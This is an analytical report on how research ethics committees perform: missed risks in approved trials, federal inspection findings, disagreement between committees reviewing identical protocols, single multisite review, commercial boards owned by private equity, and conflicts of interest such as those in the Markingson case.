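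Sometimes experts disagree about whether a committee missed anything. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT assigned premature babies at 22 American sites to higher or lower oxygen levels, to learn which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. Both levels were within the professional guidelines of the time. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed the disease, but significantly more died. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees government-funded research on people, concluded that the consent documents approved at the lead site had failed to describe these foreseeable risks. It then suspended its enforcement action while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable" should mean, a definition committees need if they are to apply the standard reliably. OHRP had still not finished its guidance by January 2023,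 according to GAO.

The failure was clearer in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug. A 47-year-old man died in 2002 after 22 days of symptoms that included fever and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the review board had not made sure participants knew about them, according to Kutz. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man who was not licensed to practise medicine in the United States.

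In a more recent case, researchers at Hennepin Healthcare in Minneapolis enrolled patients in a study without their consent or a chance to refuse. The study began in August 2017 and compared two sedatives, ketamine and midazolam, in patients whom paramedics treated. Paramedics gave whichever drug the study had assigned to that period, rather than choosing by clinical judgement. The hospital suspended the study in June 2018 after a public outcry. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* reports that FDA inspectors later found serious failings, including in how the review board had approved the research.

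Cases like these show that a study can pass review and still have problems that outsiders find alarming. They are a poor guide to how often committees fail, because people rarely write about studies that a committee made safe.

### What software could check

Software could have caught some of Coast's mistakes. A simple program could look up a device in the FDA's database or check whether a licence had expired. A language model could read every page of a protocol and flag that it doesn't list most of a gel's ingredients. Deciding whether a risk is worth taking is harder to automate, and harder to test, because reasonable people disagree about the right answer.

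A fair test of such a tool would mix flawed protocols with sound ones, to measure false alarms as well as missed flaws. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 protocols have a serious flaw, and that the tool flags 90% of those but also 20% of the sound ones. It would catch 45 flawed protocols and raise 190 false alarms, so about four in five of its warnings would be wrong. Committee members might start to ignore its warnings. They might also read less carefully when the tool finds nothing, much as Coast's chair relied on a colleague's recommendation. The test should therefore compare committees that use the tool with committees that don't, as well as checking the tool's results against an answer key.

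### What committees see after approval

After approval, a committee depends mostly on what researchers and sponsors report, such as a study's progress and any serious unexpected harm. Coast had scheduled its next review of the gel study for six months after approval. Dueber told the hearing that until then, Coast would not have known whether any patient had received the gel unless someone had reported a problem.

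Reports help only if the board acts on them. The subcommittee's chairman said that another commercial board, Copernicus, had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining the reports of fraud it had received. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had begun investigating review boards partly because of that case.

Few boards seem to look for problems themselves. Of 11 boards that GAO selected for its 2023 audit, three said they tracked unexpected problems, breaches by researchers or participants' complaints, and only one surveyed participants about their experience. Boards that review research at other institutions often have no contact details for participants, so they can't ask them whether the consent form prepared them for what happened.

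### What government inspectors find

Two federal agencies inspect American review boards, and they work quite differently. The FDA visits many boards and samples a few studies at each, while OHRP visits very few and examines them more thoroughly. GAO compiled their inspections for the fiscal years 2010 to 2021:

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Boards or organisations inspected each year | About 13% | Less than 1% |
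| Studies examined per inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Inspections with adverse findings | 4% led to official action | 42% found that the board had broken the rules |

The rates in the last row are not directly comparable, because the FDA's 4% excludes objectionable practices that the agency considered too minor for official action, and two-thirds of OHRP's inspections followed an allegation. But OHRP also found violations by the board in 52% of its routine inspections, so allegations do not explain its higher rate.

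Sample size may explain some of it. If a board wrongly approves one study in 50, an inspector who picks three studies at random has about a 6% chance of including a wrongly approved one, and an inspector who picks 40 has about a 55% chance. The inspector then has to recognise the mistake.

Inspectors also look largely at procedure. In the FDA's warnings and restrictions, the most common failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Some of OHRP's findings were more substantive, such as that boards had approved research without enough information about its risks. Coast made the same mistake with the gel, and good minutes would not have prevented it.

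Penalties were rare. Over the 12 years, OHRP restricted no boards and the FDA restricted the work of eight, for example by stopping them from approving new studies. Two organisations closed their boards after inspections. The FDA can also disqualify a board, but this may take a long time. FDA inspectors found violations at a board called TABS RRC in 2000, 2007 and 2012 before the agency disqualified it for repeated breaches that affected participants' rights or welfare.

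Neither agency has measured whether review protects participants. GAO recommended that they find a way to do so, and the health department agreed, but no validated measure exists. Accreditation does not test this either, because the main American accreditor examines policies and interviews staff but does not audit a board's meetings or decisions. A board can therefore pass an inspection and be accredited without anyone having tested whether it would notice a dangerous study.

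## How consistently different committees judge the same project

Committees that review the same project usually give the same broad answer, because most ask for changes. They agree much less about which changes to ask for, and a project that one committee refuses will often get through another.

The best-controlled evidence comes from England. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) had three committees in Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland each review the same 18 applications over a year. For each application, one committee took the lead, and the applicant received only that committee's letter. The other two received an unlabelled copy among their ordinary work. Members knew about the study and may sometimes have guessed which applications were copies.

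The three committees gave the same decision on 11 applications and different decisions on seven. Ten of the 11 were provisional opinions from all three, so most of the agreement was on deferring a final decision. They agreed much less about refusals. Six applications were refused by at least one committee, but only one was refused by all three. Another of the six received a refusal from one committee, a provisional opinion from another and a ruling from the third that it was outside the committee's remit.

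Angell and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.286, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any two committees agreed about 76% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement because provisional opinions were so common. The 95% confidence interval, −0.06 to 0.73, is compatible with either no real agreement or fairly good agreement.

Angell, the committees' administrator, picked the applications to include different kinds of study and both new and experienced applicants, so seven in 18 is not an estimate of how often English committees disagree. The study also compared only first decisions, and some of the differences might have disappeared once the applicants replied.

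### Why high approval rates hide disagreement

An invented example shows why kappa can be low when two committees nearly always agree. Suppose two committees review the same 100 applications and each approves 90:

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A refuses | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 approvals and four refusals, so their observed agreement is 0.88. But two committees that each approved 90% of applications at random would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and both refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

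(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Although the two committees agreed on 88% of applications, an applicant whom committee A refused would have had a 60% chance of approval from committee B. The high approval rate hides this inconsistency because most of the 88 agreements concern applications that almost any committee would approve. If each committee had approved only 50 applications and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76.

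Kappa is also unstable when refusals are rare. If the two committees had agreed on one more refusal, with each still approving 90, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44. Angell and colleagues had only nine refusals among 54 decisions, and they warn that kappa is hard to interpret when most answers fall into one category.

American committees that review experiments on animals were less consistent. *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) compared two committees' decisions on each of 150 protocols and found them statistically unrelated, which would put kappa near zero. The second committee approved most of the proposals that the first had disapproved. The lack of any statistical relationship is more worrying than those reversals, which also occur in the invented example even though the committees there agree more than chance predicts.

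According to the grant database Grantome, the researchers planned for 50 committees to review randomly assigned proposals that another institution had recently reviewed. The second committee would have lacked whatever the first knew about the laboratory, which may have reduced agreement. The quality of the proposals may also have reduced it. Reviewers rated 61% of them as hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, and committees that have to guess what a researcher means can easily guess differently.

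### Similar answers with different demands

Committees that review human research seem to disagree less often about whether to approve a project than about what clarifications or revisions to request. *Differences between research ethics committees* (Edwards, Stone and Swift, 2007) reviewed 26 articles that compared committees' judgements of the same protocol. Only five reported that some committees approved what others rejected, but all 26 reported different requests for clarification or revision. The requests concerned consent, recruitment, risks and benefits, compensation and the science. Most of the articles were anecdotal reports by researchers seeking approval for a study. Researchers who got approval easily had less reason to write one, so the 26 articles probably exaggerate how often requests differ.

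That objection does not apply to Angell's 18 applications, because nobody selected them for having caused problems. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) analysed the 54 letters that the three committees wrote about them. Consent was the most common subject, followed by scientific design, and the committees differed in the problems they identified and the remedies they recommended. Two committees that both gave a provisional opinion could therefore have asked the applicant for different changes.

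In a larger blind test, reported in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent 12 British committees the same application for a real trial. The trial would compare stopping premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion with continuing them, both of which are common practice. Staff would explain the trial to parents and enrol each baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial after correspondence or discussion, and three refused it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. The 12 came from the 27 committees that had agreed to take part in such an exercise, out of 88 that the Health Research Authority approached.

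The Authority has also run exercises called shared ethical debates, in which about 20 committees review the same real application, which has already been through the system. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes of two debates, one about Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections and the other about a "safer sleep box" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. Australian researchers later adapted the method for *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity Report on Findings* (Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein, 2025). They invited all 188 registered Australian committees with accessible contact details to review an invented request to reuse data from a trial on premature babies, and 18 returned a review. In one version of the request, parents in the original trial had consented to related research. In the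 other, the consent form did not mention future use, and the applicants asked the committee to waive consent.

| Project | Committees | Approved | Changes or information needed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions (final opinions) | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese herbal medicine | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Safer sleep box | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Data reuse, parents had consented | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
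| Data reuse, consent form silent | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In every row, a minority of committees refused a project that the others would approve or consider further. The committees refused in 18 of 65 reviews (28%), whereas English committees refused only 4% of drug trials in 2023/24. Organisers tend to choose contentious projects for these tests, so the figures show how committees handle hard cases. In the last four rows, the committees also could not question the applicant, which may have turned some provisional opinions into refusals.

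The numbers are too small to support the claim in CT:IQ's *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity Executive Summary* that the Australian committees were "significantly less likely" to approve the request outright when the consent form did not address it. If the wording had made no difference, both approvals would have fallen in the smaller group by chance about one time in ten.

Trace and Kolstoe also tried to measure agreement about reasons. They sorted the committees' comments into themes, called a theme a "top theme" if about half the committees or more had raised it, and scored each committee by the share of its themes that were top themes. Only eight of the 130 themes in the herbal medicine study were top themes, and the average score was 0.23. The average was 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for the transfusion trial, whose published minutes Trace and Kolstoe analysed in the same way.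 Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5.

This score is a doubtful measure of quality, because a committee can score higher by raising fewer themes. One committee reviewing the sleep box raised 11 of the 14 top themes and 20 others, and scored 0.35. Another raised seven of the top themes and nine others, and scored 0.44. If only one committee noticed a real danger, mentioning it would lower that committee's score. Still, the low averages show that most of the themes any one committee raises would not come up at most other committees.

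### Why committees disagree

Committees reach different judgments partly because they notice different things. The number of themes they raised about the same project varied three- to four-fold. The Australian committees raised 47 themes between them, and 36 appeared in fewer than half of the reviews. Minutes may omit points that members discussed and found unproblematic, so a committee may have considered a theme that its minutes don't mention. But some committees clearly misread the file. Several complained that the data should have been destroyed after five years, although the application had not promised that.

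Committees also apply different standards to the same facts. In the Australian exercise, 35% of the comments on whether the data were de-identified accepted the applicants' statement that they were, and 35% disputed it. The national rules allow a waiver only if asking for consent again would be impracticable. One committee member saw no way for researchers to go back to the parents, while another committee thought it feasible to contact all of them. Lisa Eckstein, one of the researchers, asks in ARDC's *Same Data, Different Decisions* whether "impracticable" means impossible, expensive or merely burdensome. The rules leave each committee to decide which meaning to apply.

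American review board experts differ in a similar way about studies that use only existing records. One expert consulted for *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* said that some conservative institutions might class a study of sensitive, identifiable records as more than minimal risk, while others would class it as minimal risk. This classification can determine whether researchers may proceed without asking for consent.

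Local conditions can justify different answers. If hospitals already differ in how they treat a disease, joining a trial changes a patient's care more at some hospitals than at others, so the added risk also varies. State laws differ too. But local conditions explain little of the disagreement in the controlled tests. Angell's three committees served neighbouring counties, and the 12 British committees reviewed the same documents for one national trial.

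The interviews in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* suggest that defenders of local review, who often appeal to community values, are partly describing local knowledge instead. The examples board members gave often reflected things they knew, such as facts about a particular researcher or the people likely to enrol. A real difference in values would be a reason to keep the decision local, but a hospital can easily pass on a fact about its patients to a distant board.

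The rest is chance, such as who attends, who speaks first and how late in the meeting a project comes up. A British committee may have up to 18 members and can meet without all of them, so attendance may change from one meeting to the next. Global Health Bioethics' *Should ethics committees seek to be consistent* (2012) mentions concerns that single committees have decided the same protocol differently at different times, but gives no rate. A committee, or an AI review board judging a product launch, could measure its own rate by reviewing some old files again without knowing it had seen them before. If it disagreed with its past decisions as often as with other committees, differences in standards or local conditions could not explain much of the disagreement between committees.

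### Whether inconsistency matters

Some ethicists think a degree of inconsistency is worth accepting. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) describes a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. They can follow fixed rules, which make decisions consistent but exclude many morally relevant details, or use discretion, which lets those details count but makes decisions less consistent. The paper compares review boards with judges who sentence criminals, and favours discretion with some safeguards.

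The comparison with sentencing is a better defence of reaching different decisions on different projects than of reaching different decisions on the same one. A judge with discretion can be more lenient to someone who stole food than to someone who stole jewellery, but it doesn't follow that the same thief should get a longer sentence from another judge. When 12 committees read an identical file, they all have the same details, so sensitivity to detail can't explain their disagreement.

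A better argument is that reasonable people can weigh the same considerations differently. For example, a parent's right to decide and the value of a trial that enrols nearly every eligible baby both matter, but no further fact will settle exactly how much weight each deserves. Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* adds that disagreement between boards lets people discuss why they differ and move towards a public consensus. It proposes routine review across boards and public comment on decisions. Without such measures, boards rarely see one another's reasoning, so the benefit is mostly hypothetical. The Australian committee with the lowest consistency score was highly confident that others would decide as it had.

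The transfusion trial is a good test of the moral-disagreement argument, because some of the committees' demands were incompatible:

- One committee considered it essential that parents sign something, whether to opt in or to opt out. Another worried that asking parents to sign an opt-out form could put undue pressure on them.
- One wanted the two-page information sheet rewritten to make sure it covered everything in the national guidance. Another found the sheet too long and complex.
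- One suggested telling parents that taking part in research "may confer non-specific benefits". Another wanted every reference to benefits removed.

No single set of documents could have met all of these demands. Some of the conflict was plainly moral: one of the committees that refused the trial regarded opt-out consent as "recruitment without consent", and a committee that believes this should refuse. But much of the rest ended when the researchers replied. A committee that had called the opt-out process unethical accepted it after seeing more data on its use. The committee that wanted the information sheet rewritten dropped its demand when the researchers showed that the sheet left out nothing in the guidance. The committee that had wanted no mention of benefits accepted the sentence about non-specific benefits. Deep moral disagreements don't usually end after an exchange of letters,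 so these were probably differences in information or habit.

The minutes Trace and Kolstoe examined also count against a purely moral explanation, because the researchers found no clear reason why committees with similar recorded discussions reached different opinions. If a committee refuses a project on principle, its minutes should record the principle.

It seems right to tolerate different verdicts when committees can state the principle that divides them, but to be much less tolerant of conflicting conditions. If neither of two incompatible demands can be shown to protect participants better, a committee should offer its preference as advice rather than as a condition of approval. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* accepts that some variability is unavoidable, but describes sponsors and investigators scrambling to meet contradictory requirements.

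When a question has a right answer, such as whether a form leaves out a known risk, disagreement also shows that at least one committee is wrong. If all 100 cases in the invented example were of this kind, the two committees' 12 disagreements would mean that at least 12 of their 200 decisions (6%) were mistaken. The true rate could be much higher, because committees can agree and both be wrong, like the boards that approved the same badly designed protocols in Goldman and Katz's test. Committees could become perfectly consistent by approving everything, so consistency is worth pursuing only alongside a check on whether the decisions are good.

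### Shared test cases and precedent

England began its shared ethical debates in 2008 to check consistency. According to the Health Research Authority, the exercise was hard to fit into busy meetings, suitable applications were hard to find, and staff spent many hours analysing minutes, so committees waited too long for the results. The Authority therefore tried an online survey of individual members between September and December 2023. The first survey, on payments to young people and their families for taking part in research, drew 207 members, compared with about 140 in a typical shared debate, and the results came back much faster.

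The new exercise, however, aims to build consensus on a current issue, and it collects opinions from individuals who have not deliberated together. It can show that members disagree about gift vouchers, but not whether two committees would treat the same application the same way. Although the exercise is a quicker way to discuss disagreements, it leaves England without a regular way to measure them.

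Committees in the old exercise knew it was a test, which made it a weaker measure. Some raised a great many points and others surprisingly few. Warren and colleagues suspected that some Australian committees had also treated the task as a test of how many problems they could find. Neither country has reported whether committees agreed more after taking part. Comparing average scores from year to year wouldn't show this, because the scores depend heavily on the project.

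Another remedy is to keep a record of past decisions, as courts do. *Managing What You Can't Measure* argues that a board should know what it decided in similar cases, and justify any departure by the facts of the new protocol or by new ethical arguments. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" built by Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Canada, which sorts past decisions by themes such as consent, study design and privacy. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* points to a similar practice at the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on the use of medical records in England and Wales. Keeping such records should make decisions depend less on which members are serving.

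Building these records is laborious. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, piloted a tool for summarising decisions so that later reviewers could search them, and found the work harder than they had expected. No such system had been widely adopted by then. Keeping its own file may also make an institution more consistent with itself but no more consistent with others. If one board began by accepting opt-out consent and another by rejecting it, each could go on citing its first decision for years. Sharing files between boards would at least expose the conflict. Ohio State University does something similar on a small scale, with a policy committee that takes up widespread inconsistencies among the university's own boards, according to Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*.

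### Single review of multisite studies

Having only one committee review a study is the most direct way to stop committees from contradicting each other about it. Britain does this for studies at several sites. The United States first required it for multisite studies supported by the National Institutes of Health, and now requires it for most federally funded multisite research.

The American rule has not fully ended duplicate review. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of people who run or oversee these reviews. Most institutions still required researchers to submit the study internally, and some of the internal reviews amounted to a second full review. Institutions remain responsible for the research at their site and must check that they have the staff, equipment and pharmacy capacity,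 but they can do this without going through all the criteria for ethical approval again. Participants thought that coordinating a single review often took more effort than it saved for low-risk studies, which most institutions can approve in under two weeks.

A single board may also miss local facts. The workshop's examples included approving research that conflicts with a state's law, or assuming that a treatment is standard everywhere when some hospitals don't use it. Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024), in *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, surveyed a panel of experts on this. Of the 20 who answered, 16 thought current processes adequately considered state and local laws, but only nine thought they adequately considered participants' characteristics. Morain and colleagues add that limited evidence suggests single review may shorten the wait for approval,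 but that its effect on participants' protection is less clear. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* is more critical. It cites studies in which the burden persisted or grew, and notes that the rule does not cover industry trials without federal funding.

Even if single review worked smoothly, it would hide inconsistency between committees without removing it, as both Edwards and colleagues and Gale and colleagues point out. If the transfusion trial needed approval from 12 hospitals, each with one of the 12 committees, three would refuse and the trial would go ahead at nine. Under single review by one of those committees, chosen at random, the trial would have a 75% chance of going ahead at all 12 hospitals and a 25% chance of going ahead at none, unless the researchers appealed or tried again. The researchers would get one answer, but it would still depend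 on which committee reviewed the trial, and nobody would see that another committee would have answered differently.

One option between a single review and a dozen separate ones is for a board to accept an earlier board's approval without reviewing the study again, as some did in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*. This saves work, but the study gets no second opinion. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* surveyed Indian researchers and committee members, and found that only 21% of the researchers and 31% of the members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site. The researchers' most common choice was one designated committee (30%), while the members' was a joint review (32%).

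A national service could measure how much its committees disagree while keeping single review. If England sent one in 50 of its full applications to a second committee, without telling either committee about the other, it would get about 49 double reviews a year, compared with the 18 applications in Angell's study. Only the first committee's decision would count, so no applicant would wait longer.

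## How dependence on the parent institution affects review

Most ethics committees depend in some way on organizations that benefit when research goes ahead. A university employs most of the members of its own committee, and a drug company pays the commercial board that reviews its trials. Surveys and interviews document these ties well, but there is much less evidence that the ties change committees' decisions.

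### The channels of dependence

An institution can influence a committee by choosing or employing its members, funding it, controlling what it sees, overruling it, or deciding whether applicants may apply to another committee. The table compares a committee inside an American university or hospital, an American commercial board, and England's committees, which a national authority appoints.

| | Inside committee | Commercial board | England's committees |
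|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The institution | The company | The Health Research Authority |
| Who pays for review | The institution, often from the overheads on research grants | The sponsor or institution that orders it | Public funds, with no fee to applicants |
| Who employs members | Mostly the institution | The company employs some and pays others for their time | Nobody, as members are volunteers |
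| Where information comes from | The applicant, colleagues and visits to research sites | Mostly the applicant and sponsor | The applicant |
| Who can reverse a refusal | Nobody at the institution | Nobody at the institution | A second committee, on appeal |
| Whether applicants can go elsewhere | Only if the institution agrees | Yes, sponsors can hire another board | They can appeal or reapply |

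American law protects a board's decisions better than it protects the board's members. A dean cannot approve a study that the board refused, but the university can replace the members when their terms end. Owners of commercial boards can also replace members. A former executive of Western, the oldest commercial board, recalled that a private equity firm bought it in 2012 and replaced outside panel members with employees (Bogdanich, Kessler and Singer-Vine, 2025, *How Private Equity Oversees the Ethics of Drug Research*).

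Employment can put pressure on a review board member even when no one gives an order. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of review boards at 34 American institutions. One board included a junior doctor who told senior colleagues in his department what was wrong with their protocols. The board warned him that the department might resent it and offered to let him step aside, but he carried on. At another institution, a co-chair said that when an investigator came in to explain his study, the mood was like a locker room, and wondered whether a regional board without such friendships would be stricter.

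Institutions also control what information their boards receive. The office that manages researchers' financial conflicts often told the board that it had dealt with a conflict but not how. One board found out about a major conflict only because it shared office space with the grants department.

The power to overrule can also stop good research. At one university, researchers wanted to use employees' health records to check whether low-paid staff had the same access to care as better-paid staff. The president and administration blocked the study, citing confidentiality. The board member who told Klitzman about it pointed out that the university was judging research that might embarrass it.

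Dependence can make review too strict as well as too lenient. Between 1998 and 2002, the US health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Inspectors concentrated on missing paperwork, and universities responded by hiring compliance staff. A university that fears losing its grants has a reason to want complete paperwork, whether or not it protects research participants.

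In England, the hospital running a trial neither appoints nor pays the committee that reviews it, which removes the most obvious ties between them. But most members have a professional background in research or care, so some presumably know the applicants. The Authority also sets targets for how quickly committees work, which puts pressure on them but doesn't favour any particular sponsor.

### Commercial boards and their owners

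GAO calls a review board independent if it has no affiliation with an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Such boards may be run for profit or not. They made up only 2% of American boards in 2021, but they review a large and growing share of research on investigational drugs:

| | 2012 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent boards | 25% | 41% | 48% |
| University boards | Largest share | 48% | 42% |

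The last two years may exaggerate the trend, because the pandemic halted much university and hospital research. The figures also leave out medical devices and any research that does not involve a regulated drug.

The number of independent boards fell as their share of the work grew. In April 2021, 31 organisations had such boards on the federal register, but GAO estimated that only about 19 were still operating them at the time of its audit. Private equity firms had bought and merged boards. WCG formed in 2012 from Western and Copernicus, and later acquired four more boards. Advarra formed in 2017 from two boards that had already absorbed six others, and it has since added three. In 2021 these two companies reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data.

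Sponsors like independent boards mainly because they are fast. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards inside institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few for a reliable average, but most of the experts GAO consulted also thought independent boards were faster. Independent boards meet more often and can pay their members, while members of university boards are volunteers with other jobs.

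Most of the experts also worried that the emphasis on speed or profit might draw attention away from harm to participants. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, presents the claim that these boards are "beholden to their clients" as a finding. In GAO's text, it is the opinion of some experts, one stakeholder organisation and one review board. The claim may well be true, but GAO did not test it.

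Bogdanich and colleagues found closer ties between reviewers and companies with a financial interest in the trials. In late 2019 Novo Holdings, the parent of the drug company Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG, and two of its officials later joined WCG's board of directors. WCG reviewed 17 of Novo Nordisk's trials in the seven or so years before the investment, about two a year, and at least 46 in the six years after, or nearly eight a year. The investment firm Blackstone and another fund bought a majority stake in Advarra, which reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in a Blackstone portfolio.

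WCG has said that it keeps its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews, and Advarra says Blackstone has never tried to influence one. The Novo figures are consistent with WCG's statement. Novo was looking for new uses for semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic, and other drug companies were also turning to commercial boards, so WCG might have received much of this work without the investment. Even if the investment did win WCG the work, that would not show whether it affected WCG's decisions, and the reviews are confidential.

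Advarra approved a drug trial whose protocol withheld genetic test results from volunteers. The tests had shown that 274 of them were predisposed to brain injuries if they took the drug. Two of these volunteers died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. It's hard to see how people could consent properly without results that affected their risk so much. Advarra replied that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same protocol. If panels with other owners made the same choice, private equity probably doesn't explain Advarra's approval.

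The evidence on work inside the companies is also disputed. Three former Advarra employees described quotas for processing consent forms, and one said staff could earn a bonus for exceeding a certain number. Advarra denies both claims. It also says it recommends changes to the vast majority of protocols, but most boards do the same.

Federal rules do not require boards to manage conflicts that arise from their organisation's business, but ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample had procedures for this. Some independent boards forbid members to own shares in the company and keep sales staff out of meetings. Some universities bar the official responsible for attracting research money from serving on the board, and require a member from outside the institution to attend every meeting. Such rules can stop a sales manager from pressuring a reviewer, but the reviewer still knows that a dissatisfied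 client can take its next trial elsewhere.

### What committee members report

Two surveys asked members of American academic review boards about their own ties to industry, such as consulting, paid speaking or royalties. *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006) reported on a random sample of 893 members at 100 institutions, of whom about two-thirds replied. Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues (2015), in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members*, repeated many of the questions in 2014:

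| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a tie to industry | 37% | 32% |
| Members who felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a protocol | 19% | 10% |
| Members who thought a colleague had not properly disclosed a tie | 11% | 7% |
| Members with a conflict who said they always disclosed it | 55% | 80% |
| Members with a conflict who had voted on the protocol concerned | 35% | 25% |

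The most encouraging result is the fall in pressure to approve, which was too large to be due to chance, unlike the falls in industry ties and conflicted voting. Still, if one member in ten feels this pressure, a typical board of ten includes one of them. The survey does not show whether those members gave in.

A tie to industry does not always create a conflict of interest. A heart specialist who advises one drug company has no financial stake in most of the protocols a board sees. In the first survey, only 15% of members had seen a protocol in the past year from a company they had a tie to, or from its competitor. Federal rules forbid members in that position from voting on the protocol, but of the 62 voting members it applied to, 12 said they always voted and 40 said they never did.

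Eric Campbell, who led the second survey, suggests in *IRBs have improved polices regarding COIs, but some problems remain* (2015) that some of the members who broke the rules may not have known them, or that the board may have needed them to make up a quorum. Nearly a third did not know whether their board had a policy on conflicts. Chairs may not know what is happening either. In a later survey, every chair who had recently dealt with a conflicted member said that no such member had voted, according to the Harvard Gazette (2009). The two surveys asked different people about different years, so some of the chairs may have been right.

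In the first survey, 85.5% of members had never thought that a colleague's relationship with industry improperly affected a decision, and fewer than 3% thought it happened sometimes or often. Most thought that experience of working with industry helped when reviewing its protocols. This is only weak evidence against a serious problem, because biased members may not notice their bias and can hide it from others.

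Bias can also work against a study. Vogeli and colleagues found signs that some members showed bias against industry when presenting protocols to their boards. Klitzman's interviews suggested that members might help their friends or obstruct their rivals. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, because obstruction by rivals on one board does not correct favoritism by friends on another.

### The Markingson case

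The University of Minnesota's handling of one patient's death is among the best-documented failures of an internal committee. In November 2003 a psychiatrist there enrolled Dan Markingson, a young man with a mental illness, in a trial comparing antipsychotic drugs. The day before, a court had ordered Markingson to undergo treatment, and he faced commitment to a state hospital if he did not cooperate with his treatment plan. The psychiatrist ran the trial and had also given the court a written statement supporting the order. AstraZeneca, which makes one of the drugs, paid for the trial. Markingson's mother repeatedly warned the researchers that he was not getting better. He killed himself in 2004.

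Minnesota's legislative auditor, James Nobles, investigated the case a decade later. MPR News' *Legislative auditor blasts U over ethics, conflicts in drug trial patient's suicide* (2015) reports that Nobles called the review board's examination of the death "superficial". The board had not looked at medical records and had taken all its information from the psychiatrist, who had a financial incentive to keep Markingson in the trial. According to the auditor's findings, posted in 1boringoldman's *from Minnesota* (2015), the psychiatrist had told the board that each participant would have an advocate, but Markingson had none with him when he signed the consent form.

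Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the university and a persistent critic of its conduct, obtained the board's minutes in 2013. In The Hastings Center's *Getting By with a Little Help from Your Friends*, he writes that the chair of the panel that received the report of the death worked in the psychiatrist's department. The chair's boss was a co-investigator on the trial. AstraZeneca had paid the chair $5,200 that year and more than $149,000 in total. The minutes recorded no recusal. The chair also sat on the committee that managed conflicts of interest for the university's health centre.

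Almost every channel of dependence is present in this case, but it's unclear how much difference they made. Nobles said it was impossible to know whether the trial had contributed to the suicide. It's also impossible to know whether a chair without a conflict of interest would have asked for the medical records, since boards commonly rely on what investigators report. Coast, the commercial board that approved a fictitious gel, had no colleagues to protect and still failed to ask for basic evidence.

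A lack of expertise may also have weakened the board. The university commissioned an outside review of its research protections. AAHRPP, the main American accreditor of such programmes, recruited the six reviewers and handled the logistics but had no part in what they wrote. Their report, published with *A Prefatory Note on the Final Report* (2015), covers the board's work from 2011 to 2014, long after Markingson's death. It found "weak and often inadequately expert review of research". Neither of the two panels that the board set up to investigate matters in psychiatry had a member with expertise in the field. Staff also told the reviewers that a few researchers in the psychiatry department had created a "culture of fear" around efforts to protect participants better. More independence would help with the fear, but the panels also needed expertise in psychiatry.

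Dependence seems to have caused the clearest harm after the death. The University of Minnesota's leaders repeatedly cited earlier reviews as a reason not to investigate further, and Nobles found that they had made misleading statements about how thorough those reviews were. An institution that controls both its committee and any inquiry into that committee can leave a mistake uncorrected for years. When Nobles's report came out, the university's president apologised to the family and said that the university would suspend enrolment in drug trials. The university then worked through 63 recommendations from the outside review between June 2015 and December 2016.

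The university also paid for the outside review, yet the report was harsh. The university had given the reviewers complete discretion over the report's content. When it sent them 11 comments on the finished report, they conceded several factual errors in a public note but did not change their conclusions. They also had careers elsewhere, so they did not depend on the university for their next job. Payment seems to influence a review less when the payer cannot edit the report and the reviewers do not need more work from the payer.

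### Whether conflicts change decisions

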